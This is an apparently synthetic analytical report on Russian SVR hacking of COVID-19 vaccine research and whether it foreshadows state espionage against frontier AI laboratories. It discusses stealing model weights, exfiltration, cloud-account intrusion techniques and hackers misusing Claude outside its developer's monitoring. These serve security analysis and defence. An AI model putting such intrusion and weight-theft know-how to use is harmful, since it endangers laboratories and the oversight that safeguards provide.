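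EMA said that the leakers had tampered with the documents, and *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reported that EMA considered this intentional. Ten days later, EMA said that the individual emails were authentic, but that somebody had selected and combined messages from different users and added titles. The journalists complained that EMA would not show them evidence of the tampering, citing the police investigation.

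The leak appears to support Borogan's theory. The Dutch analyst thought that, if the documents had been doctored, the obvious aim was to discredit EMA and the vaccines it was judging, and that the method fit a state actor. The leak had little effect, at least in the Netherlands, where people who already distrusted vaccines shared the story, hardly anyone else noticed it, and the proportion of people willing to be vaccinated rose. The analyst warned that the hackers might release more when EMA approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, since they had published only part of what they took.

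The evidence that Russia was behind the EMA theft and leak is much weaker than the evidence that it targeted vaccine developers. The Dutch analyst wrote that it was impossible to say with certainty who was responsible, and that the press suspected Russia because the documents had appeared on a Russian website, among other places, though anyone could have posted them there. The Volkskrant report is better evidence, but it relies on unnamed people close to the investigation, and EMA had still not named a culprit in March 2021. Engadget's summary of the report describes what the Russian intruders wanted to read but does not say they leaked the documents. Chinese spies had reportedly also broken into EMA that year, so the person who stole the delivery figures and the person who posted the emails may have worked for different governments, or for no government.

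Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021) attributes the Russian part of the operation to "a Russian intelligence agency" without naming it. The agency could have been the SVR, whose interests the operation fits, but the GRU also spies on international bodies.

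## How governments responded and whether the spying stopped

Britain, Canada and the United States publicly accused Russia of spying on vaccine research, and governments helped vaccine developers defend their networks. De Volkskrant's sources said Russian spies were reading the European Medicines Agency's files in the second half of 2020, probably after the accusation. If the sources were right, the accusation had at best a limited effect. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia, but gave other reasons for them.

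### Why the agencies went public

The July 2020 advisory was partly a warning to victims. It listed the malware's file traces and server addresses, which let anyone search for it, including victims the agencies did not know about. CSE urged Canadian health organisations to review the list and to get in touch if they suspected a break-in. But the hackers could also read the list and learn which of their tools and servers to abandon.

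The agencies also wanted to discourage the hackers. The security correspondent Gordon Corera wrote at the time that Western security agencies had become more willing to name hackers for this reason. Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab called the targeting "completely unacceptable" and promised to work with allies "to hold perpetrators to account", according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2020* (2020). Neither Britain nor its partners announced a penalty that day.

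Publishing jointly made the accusation more credible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* argues that governments form such coalitions partly because their evidence is secret and one country's word may not be enough. That applied here because the agencies never explained how they had tied WellMess to APT29.

Ritchie and Hazlewood (2020) noted in *UK, U.S. and Canada Accuse Russia of Vaccine Research Hacking* that the accusation risked worsening already bad relations with Russia. Moscow did not seem very worried. The Moscow Times reported that three days later its ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, told the BBC that Russia was "prepared to turn the page" and do business with Britain.

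### What exposure cost the SVR

The advisory publicly linked two of the SVR's tools to APT29 for the first time. The NCSC wrote in May 2021 that the service appeared to have reacted by changing its methods to avoid detection, including by using the free tool Sliver. The hackers therefore had to do extra work, and some victims presumably found and removed them, though no agency has published how many did.

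The change of tools also shows that the advisory did not end the break-ins at once, because the hackers still had access to some victims when they installed Sliver. They lost little by switching, since Sliver is free and could do much the same job as WellMess, which the SVR had spent years developing. Like WellMess, Sliver is written in Go, runs on several operating systems, and can communicate over ordinary web traffic, DNS or a connection on which both sides present certificates.

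Sliver may even have suited the hackers better than WellMess, because finding Sliver does not point to APT29 the way finding WellMess did after July 2020. The NCSC published rules for detecting Sliver but warned that a match did not necessarily mean APT29 had broken in.

The SVR does not seem to have given up WellMess entirely. In July 2021, a year after the advisory, RiskIQ reported at least 30 control servers in active use. One had probably been active since at least 9 October 2020, according to The Hacker News (2021). RiskIQ started from a server that somebody disclosed publicly on 11 June 2021 and found the others partly through their certificates, so the hackers were apparently still setting up servers in a way that investigators could recognise.

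SecurityWeek's headline, *Russia's APT29 Still Actively Delivering Malware Used in COVID-19 Vaccine Spying*, goes further than RiskIQ's evidence, which included no matching malware. RiskIQ did not know how the hackers were using the servers or against whom. There is no published count of WellMess servers from before the advisory, so the figure of 30 doesn't show whether the SVR was using the malware more or less than before. The servers are good evidence that the infrastructure survived, provided that they do belong to APT29.

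NTT examined only some of the servers on RiskIQ's list. These received regular traffic from computers that were in contact with the email servers of diplomatic bodies in South America and northern Africa. The pattern suggested an automated system that could collect messages over a long period. NTT found traditional political spying and no sign that vaccine developers were targeted.

The SolarWinds operation is stronger evidence that the advisory did not deter the hackers, although they had planned and begun the operation before it was published. They were inside the networks of American government agencies when the three countries accused APT29, and stayed there undetected for about five more months. The operation reached nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). Publishing WellMess's traces could not have revealed these break-ins, because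 the hackers used different malware.

By May 2021 the NCSC listed 11 flaws that the SVR had used, up from four in the July 2020 advisory, and reported that the SVR had recently been scanning for vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email servers. Some of the increase may reflect the agencies' better knowledge, but the scanning suggests that the SVR was still looking for new ways in and was not retreating.

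Other hacking groups used to react more strongly to exposure. When the security company Mandiant exposed the Chinese group APT1 in 2013, the group immediately shut down its control servers. Groups are now more likely to switch to new servers and continue, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. *Shape or Deter*, an article by a British government analyst published on the CIA's website, describes an end to cyber espionage as highly unlikely while networked societies exist, and advises those countering it to prepare for a long effort.

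The spying on vaccine developers may have stopped. In May 2021 the NCSC described it as "time-bound" targeting in 2020, unlike the SVR's permanent interest in governments, think tanks and energy. But by early 2021 the main Western developers had announced their trial results and regulators had approved several vaccines, so much of what the SVR probably wanted to know was public. If the campaign did end, that is therefore only weak evidence that exposing it made the SVR stop.

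### Protection for British developers

The NCSC made vaccines and medicines "a clear priority for the summer" of 2020. It supported the Vaccine Taskforce, the government body that decided which vaccines to fund and buy, as well as universities and drug companies. It said the July advisory had shown a wide range of drug companies that they needed to learn more about protecting themselves. This may well be true, but the NCSC was judging its own work and gave no figures.

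The NCSC's figures are mostly for the National Health Service (NHS):

| What the NCSC did, September 2019 to August 2020 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Incidents handled, of all kinds | 723 |
| Incidents related to coronavirus | about 200 |
| NHS internet addresses scanned for flaws | more than 1 million |
| Serious flaws found and reported in NHS systems | more than 160 |
| NHS machines searched for signs of intruders | 1.4 million |
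| Technical clues to possible break-ins shared with the NHS | 51,910 |

The *Annual Review* repeats several of these numbers under its heading on vaccine research, but they cover hospitals and other health services, not vaccine developers. The NCSC did not say how many universities or companies it helped, how many flaws it found there, or whether it removed any intruders.

Hospitals got more help because the health department had signed a document giving the NCSC consent to check NHS systems, whereas universities and drug companies run their own networks. The NCSC had also built its automated services mainly for public bodies. *Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's report on those services, says the agency adapted them during 2020 to support organisations critical to the pandemic response, including the vaccine supply chain. A project to extend them beyond the public sector also began in 2020,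 but much of the year went into gathering data and working through legal and policy problems.

One of these services, Protective DNS, could have been useful against the SVR. It refuses to look up internet domains known to be malicious, which can stop malware already inside a network from reaching its control server. But it could miss a copy of WellMess that contained a numerical address instead of a domain name, because that copy would not need a lookup. The NCSC's other services include one that looks for attackers on an organisation's machines and one that finds common security problems on public bodies' websites.

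The largest figures in *Active Cyber Defence* have little to do with espionage. Most of the 700,595 online campaigns the NCSC removed in 2020 were scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements and fake shops.

### Operation Warp Speed

The United States organised its protection of vaccine research around Operation Warp Speed, its programme to produce 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021. Soon after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, the NSA and the Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, began working to secure the research. The FBI and the departments of homeland security and health also took part. CyberScoop's *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research* revealed details of this work about six months later.

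The team gave companies classified and unclassified briefings on threats, scanned their internet-connected devices, passed on technical clues about state-backed hackers, and helped after break-ins. CISA assigned staff to some of the most prominent companies, and the defence agencies involved met daily. After an incident at one company, the government shared the technical details with the others. Participating companies included the vaccine developers Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, and suppliers such as Corning and SiO2.

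Scanning was probably the most useful of these services against the SVR. The hackers got in by scanning for unpatched devices, so a defensive scan could have found the same devices first. It would not have stopped them from using passwords stolen earlier, and any company that joined after about February may already have had intruders.

The programme was unusual for the agencies involved. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that health had historically ranked below threats such as terrorism and nuclear proliferation. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, argued that companies always lose to a state's hackers without government help. That was too pessimistic in this case, because the hackers mostly used published flaws that companies could have fixed themselves.

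Officials feared sabotage as well as theft. Brett Goldstein, director of the Defense Digital Service, said the main concern was hackers who might manipulate, delete or steal trial data. Altered data could have wasted months of research or led the government to buy a dangerous vaccine. Bryan Ware of CISA said that all the activity officials were seeing was espionage, but that hackers might later try to disrupt production.

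It is hard to judge how well the protection worked. Ware said only that the team had notified companies about "a number" of targeting incidents. Most of the companies CyberScoop approached declined to comment, did not reply or said little. Moderna confirmed that it had worked with the FBI in response to attempted espionage, but the hackers known to have targeted it had links to Chinese intelligence.

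Protecting companies alone could not fully secure vaccine research, because developers had to give confidential documents to regulators. Whoever broke into the European Medicines Agency got Pfizer and BioNTech's files without breaking into either firm.

### The sanctions of April 2021

The United States did not cite the vaccine break-ins when it imposed sanctions on Russia on 15 April 2021. The White House and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) gave other reasons:

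| Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Ban on US banks buying newly issued Russian government bonds directly or lending to the Russian state | Harmful foreign activities in general, including hacking and election interference |
| Sanctions on six Russian technology companies | Support for the intelligence services' hacking |
| Sanctions on 32 people and organisations | Interference in the 2020 US election and other disinformation |
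| Sanctions on eight people and organisations, with allies | The occupation of Crimea |
| Expulsion of ten people from the Russian mission in Washington | Some represented the intelligence services |

The Treasury's passage on the SVR covers the SolarWinds operation and the theft of hacking tools from a US security company, but not the targeting of COVID-19 research. A missing attribution does not explain the omission, since the NSA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service Exploiting Five Publicly Known Vulnerabilities* (2021) linked the SVR to that targeting the same day.

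Some of the sanctions may still have affected people connected with the vaccine campaign. The Treasury said that four of the six companies had supported the SVR's hacking, three of them through research and development. It did not name the operations or tools involved, so nobody outside government can tell whether any of the companies contributed to WellMess. The sanctions froze the companies' US assets and barred Americans from doing business with them, which would be a modest penalty for a firm that works mainly for the Russian state.

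The White House cited the scale of the SolarWinds operation as a reason for punishing Russia. The SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, and the victims, mostly private, had to pay for the clean-up. The vaccine break-ins were far fewer, and no government had confirmed a theft. The White House probably left them out for these reasons, rather than because it thought vaccine research mattered less.

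Even the punishment for SolarWinds was controversial. *The UK's Approach to Russian Cyber Operations Shows No Signs of Changing*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Washington had not convincingly explained how SolarWinds differed from earlier spying through software suppliers that had gone unpunished, and that allies were unlikely to copy the American measures. If governments could not agree on how to respond to SolarWinds, they were even less likely to impose sanctions over a smaller operation that copied vaccine research.

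### Whether the break-ins were unlawful

No treaty bans peacetime espionage, and most governments that can spy on others do. International lawyers therefore generally hold that spying is not unlawful in itself, although an operation can break international law, for example by damaging the systems it enters. Mark Galeotti, who writes about Russia's security services, said one could ask "so what?" about the vaccine hacking, because spying is what spies are supposed to do.

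Hacking is usually a crime under the law of the victim's country. In July 2020 the US Justice Department charged two men with working with Chinese intelligence to hack targets that included vaccine research. It announced no similar charges against the SVR's hackers that year.

In May 2020, a group of international lawyers argued in ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* that health care deserves more protection. ELAC is an Oxford University institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict. In August, Akande, Coco and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to vaccine research in *The Second Oxford Statement on International Law Protections of the Healthcare Sector*. More than 100 international lawyers signed each statement, according to Temple Law School.

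ELAC's *Safeguarding Vaccine Research* describes the lawyers' second statement as a short list of existing protections on which there is consensus. The statement, as published by ELAC, treats vaccine research, manufacture and distribution as essential medical services, but says that the law's application to the technologies, knowledge and data involved needs "fleshing out".

That concession matters for the SVR's campaign because the argument is strongest against sabotage, and the agencies accused the SVR's hackers only of copying. The second statement warns that even seemingly minor intrusions can harm the availability or integrity of research data, but copying a file leaves the original available and intact.

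The lawyers' best reply is that a victim that finds an intruder does not know whether the intruder has only copied data. A company that discovers WellMess in its research repository may have to take systems offline and check that nobody has changed its trial results, while people are dying of the disease it is working on. CSE similarly said that the hacking hindered the response to the pandemic. However, almost every victim that discovers a break-in has to clean up. If that burden alone made spying unlawful, most cyber espionage would be unlawful, including operations by the countries that accused Russia.

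Governments make international law through treaties and through practice they accept as binding, so the 100 lawyers' view carries weight only if governments agree. The governments that accused Russia avoided the legal question. Raab called the targeting unacceptable rather than unlawful, and CSE's statement cites no rule of international law. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments can clarify the law by naming the rules an intrusion broke, as they did over Russian hacking in Georgia.

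Britain had a reason for caution. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law banned intervening in another country's affairs but contained no additional specific rule against violating its sovereignty by hacking. Intervention requires coercion, and secretly copying research does not force a government to do anything. France and some other countries interpret sovereignty more broadly, and under their view breaking into a laboratory's network could itself be a violation.

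The rule that seems closest to covering vaccine theft is a promise by the G20, the group of large economies that includes Russia. At a summit in Turkey in November 2015, G20 leaders agreed that no country should use hacking to steal intellectual property, trade secrets or other confidential business information in order to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The promise is a political commitment, not a treaty, and no body decides whether a member has broken it.

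If the SVR had stolen a manufacturing process and given it to the makers of Sputnik V, which Russia sold abroad, that would look like a breach of the G20 promise. Even then, it would be debatable whether a state laboratory developing a vaccine in an emergency counts as a commercial sector. But the evidence fits tracking rivals' progress better than copying their vaccines. A government that reads a company's trial data to decide which vaccines to buy is using confidential business information for public policy, which the G20 promise does not clearly forbid. The same file could serve both purposes, so an accuser would have to prove what Russia meant to do with it.

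American officials disagreed about how much of this information needed protecting. Anthony Fauci, the country's leading infectious-disease official, was asked about Chinese hacking when he testified to Congress in July 2020. He said that anyone who stole trial results would soon read them in a medical journal anyway. Alexander replied that he would share the results and the vaccine with the world, but not the method of making it. His distinction roughly matches the G20's concern with trade secrets. The results would become public, as Fauci said, but governments were ordering vaccines before then, so an early look at a trial could have been more useful to Moscow than the manufacturing method.

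## How far the campaign is a precedent for spying on AI laboratories

The SVR targeted vaccine developers within weeks of their work becoming urgent for every government. Many governments now treat AI as a priority too, so the SVR may well target frontier AI laboratories, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. The comparison holds for motive, but it is less clear what Russia could do with stolen AI work, and the SVR's methods have changed since 2020.

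### Vaccine spying by other countries

Chinese hackers probably targeted COVID-19 vaccine research before Russian ones did. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of two Chinese men alleges that one of them, Li Xiaoyu, searched for weaknesses in the network of a Maryland biotech firm on 25 January 2020, less than a week after the firm announced that it was researching a vaccine. He allegedly examined the network of another vaccine developer, in Massachusetts, on 27 January, and turned on 1 February to a Californian company that had announced work on antiviral drugs the day before. The SVR's campaign seems to have begun at about the same time or slightly later.

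The indictment does not allege that Li got into any of these companies. The US Department of Justice's press release *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* adds that the charges are allegations and that both men are presumed innocent. The two were not intelligence officers. According to the prosecutors, they hacked partly for their own profit and partly for China's Ministry of State Security, and one of the ministry's officers gave Li malware that exploited a browser flaw unknown to the browser's maker. Li may have looked at vaccine companies without orders, because he expected to find a buyer. Whether he had orders makes little difference to a victim, because hackers who read the business news and know what their government wants can target a company as quickly as hackers with orders.

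By the autumn, more groups were targeting vaccine research. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020) reported in November that one Russian and two North Korean groups had targeted seven prominent companies working on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most of them were vaccine makers with candidates in clinical trials. The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Strontium, tried huge numbers of passwords on people's accounts. One of the North Korean groups sent fake job offers, and the other posed as the World Health Organization. Microsoft said its products had blocked most of the attacks, but it could see only attacks on its own customers.

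MSSP Alert, a security news site, identifies Strontium as APT28, which Western governments place in the GRU, not the SVR. If these attributions are right, two Russian services were after vaccine research in the same year, along with hackers from at least two other countries.

The campaign is therefore better evidence of how intelligence services behave in general than of anything specific to the SVR. That makes it more likely that AI laboratories face the same kind of spying, but it also means Russia is only one of several suspects. Most public warnings about AI theft in 2026 concern China.

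### Russian interest in AI

The best early evidence of Russian spies' interest in AI comes from the two SVR officers whom the Netherlands expelled in December 2020. AIVD said that one had sources in the high-tech sector and was interested in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology, among other subjects, while the other played a supporting role. President Vladimir Putin had told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and he approved a national AI strategy in October 2019, but speeches and strategies are weak evidence of what spies collect.

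So the SVR was collecting information on AI in the same year it was breaking into vaccine developers, but through human sources rather than malware. AIVD did not say what the officer had learned about AI or which companies his sources worked for. It did say that these technologies have military uses, including in weapons, which may have been the main reason for the SVR's interest. In 2020 few people outside the field would have thought of a laboratory training language models as an intelligence target.

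AIVD told several companies and a higher education institution about the spying, and reported one source to the Dutch immigration service. The available penalties were limited because secretly working for a foreign intelligence service was not in itself a crime in the Netherlands at the time. The government said it would look into making it a crime.

The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a Russian-speaking group that used the AI laboratory's own Claude models to run much of an espionage campaign. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29. This is a company's judgement rather than a government's. Anthropic did not name the SVR, but Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) did.

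Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Its list of target types includes no AI laboratory, but the hackers did steal AI technology. They took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, learning its design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. They also exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

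That theft looks more like the work of Line X, the KGB branch that collected Western technology, than like the vaccine campaign. The hackers wanted a particular product that Russia could use or counter on the battlefield. The theft is good evidence that Russian intelligence wants AI when the military benefit is immediate, and weaker evidence that it wants the general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI. The war in Ukraine may also be taking up most of the hackers' time. But the SVR ran the SolarWinds operation and the vaccine campaign at the same time in 2020, so a busy service can still take on another target.

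### Intrusions on the public record

There seems to be no public report of the SVR breaking into a company whose main business is training AI models. The nearest case is Microsoft, which develops its own models and has long supplied OpenAI with computing power. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read the email of some of its senior leaders and of staff in its security and legal departments. The hackers first searched for what Microsoft knew about them. At that point Microsoft had found no evidence that they had reached its AI systems, but in March it said they had used stolen information to get into some of its source code repositories.

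The SVR has therefore broken into at least one AI developer, Microsoft. But Microsoft is also one of the world's largest suppliers of email and security software, which is reason enough for a foreign service to spy on it, and nothing in its account of the breach suggests that the hackers were after its AI work.

Other thefts from the AI industry have no public link to Russia. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems. In the excerpted comments, security specialists say that a state such as China could have done the same, but they do not attribute the theft to one. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, described a wave of attacks in 2026 on software that AI companies depend on. The hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's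 threat analysts attributed one of the largest attacks in the wave to hackers linked to North Korea.

The lack of a publicly known case of the SVR spying on an AI laboratory is decent evidence against a long series of clumsy attacks, because many security companies watch the SVR's hackers and governments have become more willing to name them. It is poor evidence against one careful intrusion. The vaccine break-ins stayed out of public view for about five months, and the SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for longer. A laboratory that found the SVR in its network might also have good reasons to tell only the FBI.

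### What Russia could do with stolen AI work

Russia could read stolen vaccine research and had factories to make a vaccine, although whether it gained anything is uncertain. The information an AI laboratory holds is more varied. Its most valuable possessions include its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and results that make training cheaper or models better. It also has plans and test results that reveal how capable its next model is.

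| What a thief might take | How much data | What the thief needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trial results | Documents and datasets | People who understand trials |
| Vaccine manufacturing process | Mostly documents | Factories, biological materials and experienced staff |
| AI test results and release plans | Short documents and messages | People who understand AI |
| Algorithmic secrets | Mostly text | Researchers, and many chips for training |
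| Model weights | Probably hundreds of gigabytes or more | Enough chips to run the model |

A model's weights are the most obvious target. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, explains that training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. Anyone who copies the weights gets many of the model's abilities without paying for any of this, and can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

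Russia's lack of chips, the usual objection to the comparison, is a strong reason to doubt that it could train a frontier model of its own, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could run a stolen one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and although some still arrive through other countries, Russia is not among the leading AI powers.

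A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020 and 2021, has up to 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 of them. In practice it would need two servers with eight chips each, to leave room for its working data. In late 2021 Chervonenkis, the largest supercomputer of the Russian internet company Yandex, had 1,592 A100s, enough to hold about 100 copies of such a model.

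Those copies would run slowly by current standards, and a frontier model might be several times larger than a terabyte. Yandex would also have had to stop using its supercomputer for anything else. A hundred copies would probably be plenty for a few hundred analysts or hackers, though not for the Russian public, which an intelligence service does not need to serve.

The better objection is that Russia can download capable models for free, because several companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights. A stolen model is therefore worth only as much as its lead over the free ones, and that lead shrinks each time a better free model comes out. Vaccine data also lost value over time, but a vaccine recipe that worked in 2020 still worked a year later, whereas a year-old model may already be worse than a free one.

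Russian hackers can also use Western models over the internet, as the group in Anthropic's report did. The hackers used Claude to research targets, send phishing emails, run commands on victims' machines and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. But Anthropic could see this activity and disrupted it. It also found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against such use. Anthropic could not monitor or switch off a stolen copy of one of those models. That may be the strongest reason for the SVR's own hackers to want weights, and running a model for hacking requires far fewer chips than competing with American companies would.

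Algorithmic secrets are less useful to a country without many chips, because a method that halves the cost of training saves a great deal of money only for a company that trains large models. China therefore has much more reason than Russia to steal them. The US Department of Justice alleges that the two Chinese hackers took just 2 gigabytes from a Massachusetts pharmaceutical company, but that the files contained chemical structures, manufacturing processes and test results. These would let a competitor concentrate on the most promising research without spending what the victim had spent. Knowing which AI experiments failed is valuable for the same reason, but only to somebody who would otherwise have run them.

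A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI have accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Distillation reduces the need to steal weights, but again it mostly helps those who have the chips to train.

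### Knowing what rivals' models can do

The evidence on the vaccine campaign fits tracking rivals' progress better than copying their products. Spying on AI laboratories for the same purpose would require hardly any computing power. Russia might want to know what an unreleased American model can do, when the company plans to release it, and whether the US government is already using it. It could learn this from a few test reports and emails.

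In early December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. ProtoThema reports that officials also said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

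A foreign intelligence service would want to know exactly which standards are at risk. Such services are believed to collect encrypted messages they cannot yet read, hoping to decrypt them later, and news of a weakness could help them choose which stored messages to work on first. Russia would also learn which of its own systems the Americans might be able to read, and it could stop trusting those systems without the large amount of computing that using the discovery might take.

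Vaccine developers in 2020 and AI laboratories in 2026 are most alike in that governments have reason to want their results early. In 2020 a government needed to know which vaccines were working before their makers announced it, because it had to place orders. In 2026 a government may need to know what a rival's AI can do before the public does, because it has to protect its own secrets. In both cases the information is brief, valuable for a limited time, and wanted by a government rather than a laboratory. But AI development, unlike a vaccine trial, has no obvious final result after which the secrets become public and interest fades.

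### Moving a document and moving a model

Some of a laboratory's secrets are harder to steal because of their size. CISA found that WellMess limited each message to 5,000,000 bytes, so it would need 2 messages to send a 10-megabyte document and 200,000 to send a one-terabyte file of model weights.

At one message a minute, sending the document would take two minutes and sending the weights about 139 days. At one message a second, the weights would still take more than two days. These rates are invented and the limit was adjustable, so the example only illustrates how much harder it is to steal a model than a document with a tool built for commands and ordinary files.

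A competent intruder would send weights a different way, perhaps by logging in to the laboratory's cloud storage with valid credentials and copying the file to another account, or by using an ordinary file-transfer program. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second.

Hackers have already taken files of this size from companies. The US Department of Justice alleges that the two Chinese hackers stole 1.2 terabytes from a mechanical engineering company in the United States and Japan, and about 900 gigabytes from a Spanish electronics and defence firm. They typically packed stolen files into compressed, encrypted archives and often renamed the archives to look like images. In an earlier theft of 200 gigabytes from a Californian defence firm, they first split the archives into smaller pieces.

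An engineering company probably moves large drawings in and out of its network every day, so one more transfer is easy to miss. An AI laboratory can protect its weights better, because it needs only a limited number of machines to hold them and can cap how fast data leaves those machines. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They would not stop an intruder from taking a 10-megabyte document, since any cap loose enough for normal work would let it through. The laboratory has to protect its text in other ways, which is harder because researchers need to read, discuss and copy it to do their jobs.

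The vaccine campaign, a search for research files, is accordingly a closer precedent for the theft of a laboratory's documents than of its models.

### How the SVR gets in now

According to the FBI and DHS, the SVR had been moving from victims' own machines to cloud accounts since 2018, and the vaccine break-ins were an exception. NCSC's *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, an advisory from February 2024, describes how far the move had gone. The NCSC and its partners had seen the SVR widen its targets to aviation, education, law enforcement, local councils, government finance departments and military organisations. AI companies are not on the list, which would be surprising if the agencies had seen the SVR attack several of them.

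Getting into a cloud system usually means logging in, so the SVR concentrates on accounts. Several of its methods would suit an AI laboratory:

- It guesses the passwords of service accounts, which programs use rather than people. Nobody is there to confirm a login with a phone, so two-factor login is hard to apply, and the accounts often have extensive permissions.
- It logs in to the unused accounts of people who have left. In some cases the victim had reset every password to get rid of the hackers, and they simply followed the instructions for choosing a new one on an inactive account.
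- It steals access tokens, which are temporary passes that a system issues after a successful login, so that it does not need a password.
- It sends a user one login request after another until the user approves one, and then registers its own device as if it belonged to the organisation.

Service accounts are probably the biggest worry for a laboratory, because the programs that automate training runs and tests need access to code and weights. Laboratories also tend to attract people who move to a competitor after a year or two, leaving accounts behind. The NCSC nevertheless wrote that good basic security could deny access even to the SVR, and that rules on enrolling devices had kept the SVR out of some networks.

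Hackers still use the older methods. In the campaign that Anthropic described in 2026, the hackers stole credentials for a VPN appliance at a North African government technology authority and used them to take over the authority's central account server. They copied the full credential database and took more than 300,000 national identity records. The route was much the same as in 2020, though the kind of data was different. The same hackers also ran a cloud email operation that collected messages from at least eight organisations.

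AI has made hackers less likely to repeat the mistake of WellMess's developers, who never changed the malware's telltale function names. The hackers of 2026 had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware, then alter and rebuild it until the products no longer did. Publishing traces of the malware, as the agencies did in 2020, would hinder such hackers much less, because they might only have to wait for their agents to finish another version.

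Spies can also get into a laboratory through its staff or its suppliers, though neither route is known to have been used in the vaccine campaign. The Dutch network shows that the SVR will recruit people who work or used to work at the companies it is interested in, and a researcher who knows how a model was trained can describe it without using a computer. A supplier may be easier to break into than the laboratory. The US Department of Justice alleges that the two Chinese hackers got the data of at least two drug companies from a research and testing firm that worked for them, and the theft from Mercor in 2026 was similar. The SVR itself used a supplier in the SolarWinds operation.

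### Protection then and now

Outside assessments of AI laboratories' defences usually refer to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each intended to stop a more capable kind of attacker, from amateurs up to the most important operations of the strongest states. It is useful for measuring defences, but the study's description of the industry is more than two years old.

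In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim about Anthropic has better support. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in a risk report that August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, but this does not show whether the *Financial Times* was right about OpenAI.

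Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also said that neither was fully at level three, "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. She was speaking of China, but Russia's services are among the most skilled in the world, and a company that cannot keep out China's should not count on keeping out the SVR.

A laboratory at level three would still have a good chance against the methods of the vaccine campaign, which relied mainly on published flaws and stolen passwords that criminals also use every day. But the campaign is a poor guide to how hard the SVR can try. In the same months, the service was inside nine US federal agencies through the SolarWinds compromise, so a laboratory that prepared only for the vaccine campaign's methods would be underprepared for the SVR.

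The US government's help for vaccine developers under Operation Warp Speed included classified briefings and scans of their devices. It seems to give AI laboratories less help. Rosen argued in December 2026 that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise, which suggests that they do not get enough of either. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have issued a warning about distillation, but a public advisory is the most basic help that agencies offer. Some help may be secret, as the details of the vaccine programme were at first.

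Laboratories have partly made up for this by hiring people with the expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. It quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence company, as saying that spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries. Strider sells this kind of intelligence and has reason to emphasise the threat, but the public evidence supports it on this point.

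The AI laboratories also have advantages that most vaccine developers lacked. They know that states are interested in them, whereas a university department had only weeks to realise this in early 2020, and they can pay for excellent security staff. But they have strong reasons to delay the most effective measures. Rosen listed isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research while competitors carry on. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

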